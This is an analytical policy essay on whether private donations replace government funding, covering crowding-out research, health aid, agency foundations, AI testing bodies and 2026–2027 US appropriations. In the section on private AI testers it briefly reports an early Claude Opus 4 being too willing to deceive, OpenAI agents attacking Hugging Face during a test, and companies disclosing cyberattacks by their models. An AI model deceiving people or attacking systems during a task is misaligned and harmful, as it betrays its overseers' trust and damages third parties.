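Public colleges in the United States are a good place to look for private money directly replacing government money, because they receive state funding every year and large private donations. In *Does the Government Free Ride?*, Becker and Lindsay (1994) asked whether states cut their own support in response to those gifts. Later researchers usually credit them with finding that states withdrew about a dollar for each dollar donated.

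The newer estimates vary a lot. Sav (2012), in *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education*, followed more than 1,000 public colleges and found that state funding fell by 83 cents for each donated dollar, with drops of 71 cents at research universities and $1.10 at two-year colleges. For comparison, the article gives 45 cents for the 1960s and $1.07 for the 1980s, the latter probably from Becker and Lindsay.

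An offset rate above one would mean that a college ends up poorer because someone gave it money. A legislature is unlikely to do that on purpose, so these figures probably contain considerable statistical noise. An earlier article by the same economist makes this more likely. *Private Giving Crowding Government Funding in Public Higher Education* (Sav, 2010) estimated the overall offset at only 43 cents per donated dollar, and found that states added between 32 and 92 cents per donated dollar at two-year colleges and those that award master's degrees. The two studies, published two years apart, reach opposite conclusions about whether a gift to a two-year college makes the state give more or less, and neither is precise enough to plan a grant around.

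Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, explains why an economist might expect government cuts to fully offset private gifts. In his model, each person has an income, pays a tax and makes a gift. The tax and the gift fund the same public good, such as disease control, and both reduce what the person has left to spend, so only their sum affects the outcome. If someone gives an extra dollar, a government that had already chosen its preferred level of disease control can restore the same outcome by cutting that person's tax by a dollar, which is an offset rate of 1.

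This result relies on a benevolent government that is trying to get total funding right, an assumption Heutel calls dubious. It also assumes that the government is already spending something on the program. If an administration wants to spend nothing on a program and already does, it has nothing left to cut in response to a private gift. The model therefore predicts that private gifts will displace the most government spending when the government values the program, and almost none when it is hostile to it.

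Heutel then tested the idea on about 29,000 American social service charities, using their tax returns from 1998 to 2003. A flood or a recession can raise both donations and government grants, which would hide any reduction in grants caused by donations. He therefore looked for something that affects donations but shouldn't affect grants, and chose membership dues. Charities with more members tend to receive more donations, but governments have no obvious reason to base grants on what members pay for benefits such as a newsletter.

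In five of Heutel's six samples, government grants fell by between 30 cents and $1.90 for each additional dollar of private donations, but none of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the sixth sample, which left out the largest recipients, grants rose with donations. Heutel concludes that private donations crowd out government grants, which is a stronger claim than his estimates support. The later journal version reports no evidence of an effect.

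He found clearer evidence that government grants affect private donations. An extra dollar of grants brought in roughly 15 to 30 cents of donations, and the effect was larger for younger charities. His explanation is that donors take a government grant as evidence that a little-known charity is sound. If so, a charity that loses $10 million of federal money could also lose $1.5 million to $3 million in donations. Similarly, a respected foundation that keeps a surveillance network open may persuade a congressional committee that the network is worth funding, in which case the offset rate would be negative.

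These studies apply best to ordinary budgeting. A state legislature generally wants its colleges to stay open but has many other uses for the money, and Congress treats CDC's budget in much the same way. A donor who adds to a program that Congress is still funding should probably expect Congress to replace some of its own funding with the donor's money, although the evidence is too weak to estimate how much. The studies are a poor guide to a health department that cancels mRNA projects because it thinks the vaccines don't work, since it isn't looking for someone else to pay for them.

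### Health aid and health ministries

There is more research on how poorer countries respond to foreign money for health. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) compared aid with governments' own health spending between 1995 and 2006. It found that governments moved between 43 cents and $1.14 of their own money from health to other priorities for each dollar of health aid they received. Where most of the aid went to non-governmental organizations instead, the government's own health spending appeared to rise.

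The finding started a long argument. Many of the poorest countries had not reported their spending for whole years, and figures from WHO and the International Monetary Fund were hard to reconcile. David Roodman made the best critique in *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (Center for Global Development, 2012). He pointed out that donors may send more aid to countries whose governments spend little on health, which would produce the same pattern even if no government ever cut its budget in response to aid.

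Lu's team had used a statistical method meant to rule this out. It uses stand-in variables, called instruments, which should affect aid without being affected by health spending, and tests whether they are valid. But with too many instruments, the test no longer catches invalid ones. When Roodman reduced the number, the instruments began to fail the test. He accepted that the correlation might be real but doubted that anyone had shown what caused it. He also noted that if governments withdrew a dollar for every dollar of aid, the large US program against HIV would not have put any more patients on treatment, which is hard to believe.

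Another pair of critics, Batniji and Bendavid, retracted their reanalysis because of statistical errors. Their 2013 paper, *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, acknowledged the errors but showed that in Lu's data some governments cut their health spending when aid rose, while others held it steady or increased it. The other studies they cite vary widely. At the low end, one found that health aid to low-income countries displaced only 14 cents per dollar, and research on Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand suggests that governments there spent more on HIV as donors did.

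Lu's team defended the average, which *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013) put at 46 cents per dollar, with a likely range of 24 to 67 cents. Another critic, Van de Sijpe, argued that the data didn't properly separate aid that passes through a government's budget from aid that doesn't. In response, *The fungibility of health aid* (Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon) added 23 countries and four more years of data, and still found significant displacement.

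*Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure* (Dieleman and Hanlon, 2013) contains the most worrying result for a donor considering a bridge grant. It uses data from 119 countries and analyzes years when aid rose separately from years when it fell. An extra dollar of aid reduced the government's own spending by 62 cents, but when aid fell by a dollar, there was no clear sign that the government put any money back.

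If governments treat private grants the same way, a bridge grant could leave a program worse off. A ministry that received $10 million for its laboratories would withdraw $6.2 million of its own money, so the laboratories would gain $3.8 million while the grant lasted. When it ended, they would have $6.2 million less than before the grant. However, the estimate of how governments respond when aid falls is very imprecise, and it doesn't rule out governments replacing a large part of what they lose.

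The latest evidence is more reassuring. Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, studied 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. They counted the Gates Foundation's grants together with official aid, which makes their results more relevant to philanthropy. They found that health aid paid through governments was associated with only modest reductions in the governments' own spending, and concluded that donors should worry less about such reductions. Households in those countries also paid slightly less out of pocket for care.

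| Study | Money that came in | Fall in the government's own spending per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Sav (2010) | Gifts to US public colleges | 43 cents overall, but a rise of 32 to 92 cents at some types of college |
| Sav (2012) | Gifts to US public colleges | 83 cents |
| Heutel | Donations to US social service charities | 30 cents to $1.90 in five of six samples, none distinguishable from zero |
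| Lu and colleagues | Health aid to governments | 43 cents to $1.14 |
| Dieleman and Hanlon | Health aid to governments | 62 cents when aid rises, no clear response when it falls |
| Federspiel and Borghi | Health aid and Gates Foundation grants to governments | A modest amount |

This research is about how recipient governments respond to aid, not how Washington reacts when a foundation replaces American aid. The response of recipient governments matters because the administration's health strategy expects countries such as Uganda to take over their own outbreak work. If a foundation pays for a Ugandan laboratory that lost its American grant, the US has nothing left to withdraw, but Uganda's health ministry may put off taking over the salaries. Batniji and Bendavid suggest that governments are more likely to let aid displace their own spending on activities they were already funding. Foundation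 money should therefore be less likely to displace ministry spending at a laboratory that only the Americans ever paid for than at one that shared its costs with the ministry.

A donor can reduce this risk in several ways. Federspiel and Borghi note that a government can only adjust its budget for money it can see and predict, so a grant through an independent organization should displace less. That may conflict with the aim of handing the work over to the ministry, because the ministry has to know about the laboratory to plan for its costs. The donor could instead require the government to contribute. *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* quotes one funder who insists on a government contribution of at least 25% of the funder's own, though Senegalese officials disagreed about whether aid still displaced domestic money. Sweeney and colleagues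 found less displacement in countries where donors and the government worked through a shared plan for the whole health sector, although they had expected more because such plans leave the government freer to move money.

### What officials said and did in 2025 and 2026

Officials mostly gave reasons other than private money for the recent cuts. The health department claimed that mRNA vaccines don't work against respiratory infections, and the White House said it was cutting programs that didn't fit the president's agenda. If private money had invited the cuts, one would expect officials to have mentioned it.

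When Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced in June 2025 that the US would not honor its funding commitments to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, he cited its alleged failings on vaccine safety, not its access to private money. The Biden administration had promised Gavi $1.6 billion over five years, plus $300 million for the rest of 2025. Many scientists disputed Kennedy's safety claims, partly because he relied on a single contested study that used 40-year-old data. He could have argued that private donors would pay instead, since companies and foundations provided more than 20% of Gavi's funding in 2024 and the Gates Foundation was one of its two largest funders, according to Stambach's *US has slashed global vaccine funding*.

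Conservatives have long said that arts organizations attract enough private support to manage without federal money. When the first Trump administration proposed ending federal support for public broadcasting, it argued that stations could raise more from sponsors, foundations and members. Officials could have reasons for the health cuts that they don't announce, but because they have made this argument openly in other fields, its absence here is slightly stronger evidence that private funding didn't motivate the cuts.

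The emergency funds' rescues also came too late to have caused the USAID cuts. By March 10, 2025, the government had decided to cancel most of the agency's programs, and the funds had raised very little.

Later budget decisions are a better test of whether private money invites further cuts, and they show no obvious sign that it does. The president's request for the main global health account rose from $3.8 billion for 2026 to $5.1 billion for 2027, after donors had given more than $125 million to rescue aid programs. Congress also rejected the deepest cuts. In the malaria campaigns that GiveWell guaranteed, US funding returned in every country and ended up close to its 2024 level, which suggests an offset rate near zero. These are only a few cases, and the private money was tiny compared with a global health budget of more than $9 billion. The government might respond differently to a much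 larger rescue.

### Private gifts during shutdowns

Donors also stepped in during the federal shutdown of October 2013, which threatened to close preschool centers run by Head Start, a federal program for poor children. The billionaires Laura and John Arnold offered up to $10 million to keep centers open for about 7,000 children in six states. Congress ended the shutdown within two weeks. The following January it raised Head Start's budget by about $1 billion, which more than reversed the previous year's cuts.

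Head Start's public funding rose after this highly visible private rescue. The gift deserves no credit for the increase, but the case is evidence that such rescues don't reliably make the next cut easier.

In October 2025, during a government shutdown, President Trump announced that a friend had given $130 million toward military pay. Press reports identified the donor as Timothy Mellon, heir to a banking fortune. The gift came to about $100 for each of the roughly 1.3 million active-duty troops, and the administration covered their pay mainly by moving other Pentagon money. The shutdown ended in November, and nobody proposed cutting the military payroll because donors might cover it.

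Both gifts went to programs that Congress wanted to keep funding and had stopped funding only because of an unrelated dispute, so they are weak precedents for USAID, whose awards the administration cancelled deliberately. With the military gift, a president did publicly welcome private money for a basic federal duty, which is the kind of change in attitude that opponents of backfilling worry about, but so far this has not become budget policy.

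### A government that would not miss the program

The usual reply to the strategic objection is that letting a program collapse won't shame a government that doesn't care about it. In the table above, the government that values the $10 million program at only $4 million cuts it whether or not the foundation steps in. If the foundation refuses, it gives up $5 million of value and gets nothing in return.

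The Ebola epidemic in Congo supports this reply. The administration did not bring back USAID even after thousands of deaths and public criticism from former officials, so the closure of one more laboratory is very unlikely to change its mind.

But "the government" includes Congress, which has kept funding much of what the president wanted to end. Some members value outbreak detection enough to fund it if nobody else will, but would be happy to let a foundation pay instead. If foundations cover one cut, these are the members who could come to expect it and accept further cuts.

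The same example can show how much the prospect of a rescue should matter to them. Let V be what a program is worth to the government, C its cost, and s the chance that donors will rescue it after a cut. Keeping the program yields V − C, and cutting it yields sV on average. The government therefore cuts whenever V is less than C ÷ (1 − s). For a program that costs $10 million:

| Chance that donors rescue the program | Government cuts the program if it values it at less than |
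|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million |
| 2% | $10.2 million |
| 50% | $20 million |
| 90% | $100 million |

For most cancelled aid programs, the chance of a rescue was near the bottom of this range. The government terminated 5,341 USAID awards. Project Resource Optimization has found donors for more than 90 projects, and GiveWell and the Rapid Response Fund made 38 grants between them, some to the same programs. Donors therefore rescued about 2% of the cancelled programs, many of them only in a much smaller form, so an official who expected donors to cover a typical cut would nearly always have been wrong.

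Research on schools has found a similar pattern. Meer and Tajali (2021), in *Charitable Giving Responses to Education Budgets*, studied DonorsChoose, a website where public school teachers ask for donations. When school budgets fell, donations rose, but by far too little to replace the lost funding.

Politicians don't always calculate the odds, and one famous rescue may be more useful to them in a speech than 5,000 closures that drew little attention. Donors therefore have good reason to publicize how little they can do. The Center for Global Development recommends that foundations report together what they are funding and say openly that they can't replace government aid. A foundation can do this at almost no cost and still rescue a laboratory, whereas a promise never to help would be believable only if the foundation let a good program close.

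The risk is higher where donors are rich relative to the program's budget. The federal AI institute's appropriation is $10 million, while Coefficient Giving is on track to give more than $1 billion to AI safety this year. A member of Congress could reasonably believe that private money would cover the institute's work if public money didn't. The institute also still has a budget to cut, and the president has asked Congress to add $16 million to it. If a foundation offered the same $16 million, Congress could drop the increase and the institute would be no better off.

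## Which government functions private money can replace

Even when a grant wouldn't provoke further cuts, a program may lack something other than money. The federal AI institute, for example, needs permission to publish its test results, which no donor can give. Other programs lost little except money, and a foundation could have taken them over within weeks.

Government work can depend on four things that a donor can't simply buy:

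- legal authority, such as the power to order a quarantine or approve a drug
- classified information
- diplomatic standing, meaning that a host country deals with the visitors as representatives of another state, usually under a signed agreement
- access to unreleased AI models, which only the companies that build them can grant

Most programs mix work that needs one of these with work that needs none, so a donor has to look at individual tasks.

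### Sorting the lost work

| Task | What it needs besides money | What a donor could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing wastewater | The plant operator's consent | Nearly all of it, except orders to act on the results |
| Advising on vaccines | Legal force, if insurers are to pay | The review of the evidence |
| Buying countermeasures | Drug approval and protection from lawsuits | Trials, and simple supplies such as masks |
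| Sending outbreak teams abroad | The host's consent, and diplomatic standing for work inside ministries | Treatment, training and supplies |
| Securing pathogens in foreign laboratories | Agreements between governments, and often intelligence | Equipment and salaries, once the host agrees |
| Testing an AI model for weapons-related knowledge | Access from the company, and secret information for some tests | Tests that rely on public science |

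Wastewater sequencing is the easiest government function for private money to replace. Teams read the genetic material in samples from treatment plants to look for pathogens. WastewaterSCAN, a monitoring program at Stanford and Emory universities that runs largely on donations, found H5 bird flu in Texas wastewater in 2024. But donors can't order anyone to respond to what a program finds. The virus was also spreading among dairy cows that year, and only officials could order farmers to test cows before moving them to another state.

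The Vaccine Integrity Project, which runs on philanthropic money, has shown that outsiders can review the evidence on vaccines, but their recommendations don't have the legal effect of federal ones. Most private insurers have to cover the vaccines that CDC recommends, and the federal program that buys vaccines for about half of American children follows the votes of CDC's advisory committee. A doctor can act on private advice right away, but the family may have to pay for the shot. Some states have rewritten their own rules to recognize the recommendations of medical societies, which restores part of the legal effect.

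Countermeasures are drugs, vaccines and equipment for use against outbreaks and deliberate attacks. The government is often the only large customer for products such as smallpox vaccine. CEPI could rescue the trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine for $54.3 million, but a foundation couldn't easily replace the federal promise to buy the vaccine. Only the government can authorize an unapproved vaccine in an emergency or shield its maker from lawsuits. Private funders could stockpile masks much more easily, because anyone can buy them.

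Private money can send doctors to an outbreak. Médecins Sans Frontières, which gets nearly all its money from private donors, has treated Ebola patients for decades. CDC's epidemiologists are harder to replace because many work inside foreign health ministries, under agreements between the two governments, and see case data that a charity might not. But private groups can sometimes act when officials can't. The executive order that stopped USAID from dealing with WHO during Uganda's 2025 outbreak didn't apply to foundations. A donor couldn't have released the American protective equipment in WHO's warehouse, but could have bought more and given it to WHO.

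Securing dangerous materials abroad usually starts with a treaty or agreement. The best example of private money helping is the American and Russian effort in 2002 to remove about 48 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from the Vinča institute near Belgrade. The Yugoslav authorities also wanted help with the site's spent fuel, which American officials had no authority to pay for. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation, promised $5 million for the spent fuel, and the governments moved the uranium. The money filled a legal gap, but it couldn't have replaced the government operation, which needed armed guards and Russia's agreement to take the material.

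Private money can replace some of the government's AI testing, but not all of it. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Nucleic Acid Observatory, helped build a test of whether models can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory, using questions from scientists with no access to secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* also says that much security testing needs no classified information, but that staff may need clearances to check whether a model could leak particular secrets. Nuclear weapons are the hardest subject to test privately because much of the relevant knowledge is secret by law, so a private tester can't confirm that a model's answer about a warhead is right.

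### The law on gifts to federal agencies

If a task has to stay in government, a donor might prefer to pay the agency that does it, but American law deliberately makes this difficult. An agency may not add outside money to its appropriation unless a statute specifically allows it, a rule lawyers call the ban on augmentation. O'Reilly's *Augmentation of Appropriations*, a chapter from a legal handbook, explains that an appropriation is also a ceiling on what the agency does, and that an agency with another source of money would escape some of Congress's control. For example, if Congress gave the AI institute $10 million and a billionaire added $20 million, the institute's budget would triple without Congress voting on the increase.

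Several other laws support the ban. An official who receives money for the government generally has to deposit it in the Treasury, where the agency can't spend it without an appropriation. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending more than Congress has provided and from accepting volunteer work, except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Deliberate violations of the act can be crimes. CDC therefore can't let its dismissed epidemiologists keep working as unpaid volunteers while a foundation supports their families.

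Private donors also can't top up federal employees' salaries. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), the standard reference, treats gifts to individual employees separately from gifts to agencies, and a criminal statute forbids outsiders to pay federal employees for their official work. A donor therefore can't solve the AI institute's hiring problem in the obvious way, by offering its testers the difference between a government salary and a private one.

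Many agencies are allowed by statute to accept gifts. The secretary of commerce can accept them for the department's work, so a donor could in principle already give money to the AI institute, but the secretary would decide whether to accept it and how to spend it. The limits of such powers are also disputed. When the Pentagon accepted $130 million from Timothy Mellon for military pay in October 2025, it cited its general authority to accept gifts, but some budget experts doubted that this covered salaries.

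### How the CDC Foundation works

Congress can also set up a separate nonprofit to raise private money for an agency. The most relevant example is the CDC Foundation, which Congress authorized in 1992. It opened in 1995 as an independent public charity, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* describes two laws that let CDC receive private money. Section 231 of the Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary accept gifts for the Public Health Service's work, including conditional gifts if the surgeon general recommends accepting them. The law that authorized the CDC Foundation lets CDC's director accept money and voluntary services from it. The foundation can commit a donor's money to a specific project and hire people who are not federal employees, which avoids the ban on paying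 federal staff with private money.

The CDC Foundation has raised over $2.2 billion and started more than 1,400 programs since 1995, according to CDC. In January 2019, CDC's website put the total raised at $740 million, so about two-thirds of the money arrived later, much of it probably because of Covid-19. Some of the total was public money, since the foundation also receives government grants. Its programs reached 77 countries in the latest year listed, compared with more than 130 in the 2019 version of the website.

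The foundation has raised an average of somewhat over $70 million a year, which is a lot for a charity but less than 1% of CDC's 2026 appropriation. CDC has lost about 3,810 workers. If each cost $150,000 a year, which is a guess and probably a low one, replacing them all would cost about $570 million a year, more than seven times what the foundation has typically raised.

The foundation's jump in income after 2019 shows that it can grow fast in an emergency that donors and the government both take seriously. It is much less useful when the government has decided to stop something. CDC describes the foundation's programs as complementing the agency's priorities, and the foundation can help only if the director accepts its offer. A donor could use it to pay for extra laboratory staff if CDC's leaders wanted them, but it would be a poor way to rescue work that the health secretary had just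 cancelled.

Corporate donors have caused trouble too. Coca-Cola gave the foundation money for research on obesity and diet. In 2019, researchers who read emails between the company and CDC staff reported in the Milbank Quarterly that Coca-Cola had lobbied CDC for its own purposes, including to influence WHO. This doesn't prove that its donations changed any finding. CDC says that money from the foundation never depends on results that please a partner, but a company can still influence which questions researchers ask or gain friends at the agency.

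Disclosure would help, but it has been incomplete. The House Appropriations Committee told the CDC Foundation and its counterpart at the National Institutes of Health to disclose the source and amount of every gift, and neither complied, according to AJMC's *Congress Addresses Transparency Issues Raised by the FNIH and CDC Foundation*. The CDC Foundation's *Corporations, Foundations & Organizations* lists Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and two anonymous donors among those who gave at least $50,000 in fiscal year 2020.

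Agency foundations are also generally exempt from the laws that make agencies open their records, according to *Agency-Related Nonprofit Research Foundations and Corporations* (Gallo, Hogue and Sargent, 2022). The paper describes this exemption as a tradeoff, because a rule that seems like red tape to a donor who wants to move quickly may be the only way for an outsider to check where the money went.

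### A foundation for NIST

NIST, the AI institute's parent agency, has no such foundation. The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* would create one as a private nonprofit with 11 voting board members. The commerce secretary would appoint the first board, if possible from a list drawn up with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. No Commerce Department employee could vote.

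The bill would let the foundation support "NIST associates", meaning guest researchers, volunteers and others who work with NIST but are not its employees. The foundation could pay for their fellowships, travel, housing and health insurance. This is probably the most useful provision for the AI institute. A researcher could leave a university for a year, test models alongside the institute's staff and receive a stipend that isn't limited by the federal salary scale. The foundation could also pay for new benchmarks and better facilities. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions the Institute for Progress's ideas of holding prize competitions for difficult AI tests and funding quick evaluations when a new model appears.

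However, the fellows couldn't run the institute, because the bill forbids anyone from the foundation or its programs to exercise administrative control over a federal employee. The foundation could transfer money to NIST, but that money would be subject to the usual federal limits on research funding. The bill also wouldn't give donors any power to make the institute publish a report.

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that the foundation could provide "sustained, large-scale technical capacity" and proposes a federally funded research center instead. An outside organization runs such a center under a long-term contract, as the California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so the center can pay more than the civil service. The federation estimates that a small AI center would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year and notes that recent centers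 took about 18 months to set up. This would solve the pay problem with public money, but the Commerce Department would still sponsor the center, which may not reassure anyone worried about political control.

The EPIC Act has made little progress. Sponsors introduced it in both chambers on April 1, 2025, after an earlier version failed in the previous Congress. As of May 2026, AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025) listed no action on the House version after its introduction. As of June, Congress Docket's page on the Senate version (2025) showed no action after its referral to committee. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, perhaps as part of a larger bill. Its lead Senate sponsor, Chris Coons, could reintroduce it with somewhat better odds because his party, the Democrats, is about to take control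 of the chamber.

A NIST Foundation would be slow to start even after Congress approved it. The CDC Foundation took three years to open after Congress authorized it, and the Energy Department's new foundation took nearly two years to get a board. A NIST Foundation approved in 2027 might not make its first grant until 2029.

Congress might also move the institute before then. According to Transformer, the bill that would give the institute a permanent basis in law calls for a study of moving it out of NIST. The EPIC Act would create a foundation to support NIST, so a move could leave donors with no clear way to fund the institute through that foundation.

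### If AI companies pay for the institute

The companies that the institute tests are natural donors to a NIST Foundation because they have money and an interest in technical standards, and the administration already welcomes their gifts. In October 2026 the White House announced $2.4 billion in pledges of AI tools and computing credits for federal science, including $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives*. OpenAI's pledge is 20 times the institute's annual appropriation, although credits are worth less to most agencies than cash.

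If OpenAI gave the foundation $5 million for fellows who then tested OpenAI's models, the EPIC Act would require the foundation to name OpenAI as a donor and disclose any restrictions on the gift. A board member who owned OpenAI shares couldn't take part in decisions that affected their value. But the bill doesn't ban gifts from companies that NIST tests, and its recusal rule covers the foundation's board, officers and staff, not its donors. OpenAI could wait to see the results before deciding whether to give again.

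The pressure would be stronger if the foundation had few other donors. The bill would let NIST give it between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, and calls for a plan for the foundation to support itself within five years. A fundraiser under that deadline would find it hard to turn down money from the richest industry in the country. However, the bill requires the foundation's bylaws to avoid even the appearance of compromising a government program. A strict board could read that as a reason to refuse money from any company the institute tests, but a ban in the law would be safer.

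Gifts from shareholders are harder to deal with, because much AI philanthropy has some connection to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune has paid for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. A rule that excluded every donor with AI shares would remove much of the money available. A better rule might let shareholders support the foundation generally but not choose which models it tested or who tested them.

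### Private testers of AI models

Donors who don't want to wait for Congress can fund private evaluators, including two of the best known, METR and Apollo Research. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how long and complicated a task AI models can complete on their own. It relies on donations and says it doesn't charge companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo, in London, looks for signs that models deceive their users or developers. Coefficient Giving helped fund its launch.

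Both get early access by agreement with each company, and the terms vary. METR said it had only a short time to test OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. When it tested GPT-5 later that year, it signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its public report. METR disclosed this condition and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. The approval process may not have changed anything important in the report, but readers cannot check.

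Private testers can still publish findings that embarrass a company. In 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model was too willing to deceive. Anthropic published that advice in its safety document and said it had since fixed the problem. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The Associated Press reported that the federal institute kept a low profile this year even as companies disclosed troubling cyberattacks by their models.

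An evaluator's access depends on the company's goodwill, since the company can limit or end it. An evaluator that relies on early access therefore has a reason to be tactful, even if it takes no money from the company. Donors can keep it from going bankrupt after a harsh report, but they can't make the company grant it access again.

The federal institute also relies on voluntary agreements, so a company could refuse it too. But refusing the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on two Anthropic models this year, is riskier than refusing a nonprofit. Government testers also have access to weapons experts and classified intelligence.

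### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could be a real improvement, because an outsider who sees a model during training may notice problems that a two-week test of the finished product would miss.

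Evaluators working inside a company would also depend heavily on it. Someone who uses the company's offices and computers and is bound by its confidentiality rules may learn more than METR could but have less freedom to tell the public about it. The arrangement is also voluntary, so the company could end it after a disagreement. A donor could pay the evaluators so that the company doesn't, but a written right to publish, which the company couldn't withdraw after seeing the findings, would be a more valuable protection.

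The White House accord that six technology companies signed later that month relies on outside auditors. It has no legal force, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press. AI companies might choose and pay their own auditors, as listed companies do. But the accord has no equivalent of the law that requires listed companies to be audited, or of the federal board that inspects their audit firms.

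Congress could supply some of that. Transformer describes a draft bill that would require AI companies to hire a private auditor licensed by the federal institute, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat who worked on that draft, is now reworking a separate AI bill to add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

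Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asked, in comments to the Associated Press, what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. A public body could decide who is qualified to test, compare results between companies and handle secret material. Private funders can pay for more testers, but they can't require companies to use them.

### Replacing a tester that can't publish

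Since June 2026 the federal institute has continued to test models but has not released its assessments. The government still gets the results, and presumably the companies do too, but the public no longer gets a report from an evaluator the company didn't choose. A private evaluator could partly replace that report, and how well it could do so depends mostly on the kind of model.

Private testing works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. A nonprofit with enough computing power could do much the same without needing permission, and publish whatever it found. It couldn't use classified intelligence about how foreign governments use the models, but most readers never saw that intelligence.

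A donor can't fully replace the lost reports on closed models, because the company can prevent the ones the public most needs to see. An evaluator needs the company's invitation to test a model before release. After release, it can pay for ordinary access like any other customer, but it would be testing the model with its safeguards switched on, when the public already had it, and the company could close its account.

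The closest replacement may be another government. UK AISI still publishes, and British taxes fund it, so it doesn't depend on American donors. But it too relies on the companies' cooperation, and it answers to British ministers, who could also tell it to stop publishing.

The most useful private grant is probably one that gives an evaluator enough money to refuse bad terms from companies. The grant could require the evaluator to agree on publication rights before testing starts, to disclose any part of a report that a company asked it to remove, and to say publicly when a company refuses access. People would then at least know about refusals, which is more than anyone outside the government now learns from the federal institute's tests.

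## Whether campaigning for public money achieves more

A donor with $1 million might achieve more by spending it on persuading Congress than on keeping one laboratory open. One line in a spending bill can provide more money than all private funders give to biosecurity in a year, and Congress can order the AI institute to publish its tests, which no donor can do. The case for campaigning is weaker in practice, because Congress had already voted for most of the health money by early 2026, and the bigger problem was getting the administration to spend it.

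### What Congress did for fiscal year 2026

On February 3, 2026, President Trump signed a foreign affairs bill worth roughly $50 billion. That was about 16% less than the year before but nearly $20 billion more than he had requested, according to Think Global Health. *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending* (2026), an analysis by USGLC, a coalition that campaigns for foreign aid, also counts food aid and some small programs from other bills. Its total is $51.3 billion, $20.4 billion above the request.

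The 16% figure slightly overstates the cut because the 2025 total of $61.1 billion includes $2.5 billion in emergency money that the administration never released. Without that money, the cut is about 12%.

| Budget line | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All international affairs | $61.1 billion | $31.0 billion | $51.3 billion |
| State Department's main global health account | $10.03 billion | $3.8 billion | $9.42 billion |
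| Global health security, within that account | $700 million | $200 million | $616 million |
| CDC global health | $693 million | Most programs abolished | $693 million |

Outbreak work did worse than most other health programs. The global health security line fell by 12%, twice the rate of the whole account, while malaria, nutrition and maternal health stayed level. Congress also lowered the maximum for the Emergency Reserve Fund, which pays for responses to sudden outbreaks, from $70 million in the 2024 law to $20 million in the 2026 law (KFF, 2026). Still, according to KFF, Congress gave health security three times what the president wanted and kept every global health program at CDC at its 2025 level.

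### Fiscal year 2027 in early December 2026

Fiscal year 2027 began in October before Congress had finished any of the twelve annual spending bills. The House has passed three and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin. Until December 11, the government is running on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies at roughly last year's funding levels.

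Another temporary extension is the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, told reporters that he wasn't hearing anyone talk about finishing the spending bills this year (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House budget office has asked for an extension to March 31 (Akin, 2026, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*). A dispute over money for the war with Iran could still cause a shutdown.

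The delay is fairly good news for outbreak programs, since the 2026 levels are well above what the president requested for 2027, but it's bad news for the AI institute. The president wants to raise the institute's budget from $11 million, by NIST's count, to $28 million. An extension would hold it at about last year's level, and half the fiscal year will be over by March 31. The White House has requested exceptions for programs that can't wait that long, but those in Akin's summary are for moon missions, missile defense, submarines and other military needs.

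The draft bills give some idea of what the final numbers might be. KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education* (2026) reports that the House version keeps CDC's global health funding at $693 million. The bill also directs CDC to prioritize its existing international staff and to brief Congress on its overseas presence, apparently in response to the State Department's plan to reduce it.

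The House bill would give the laboratories of NIST, the AI institute's parent agency, $725 million, according to Gates and Szakal. That is 14% less than in 2026 and slightly less than even the president requested. The Senate draft would provide $1.1 billion for all of NIST, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The House bill would provide about $1.03 billion, excluding local projects. The Senate summary has no separate figure for the AI institute.

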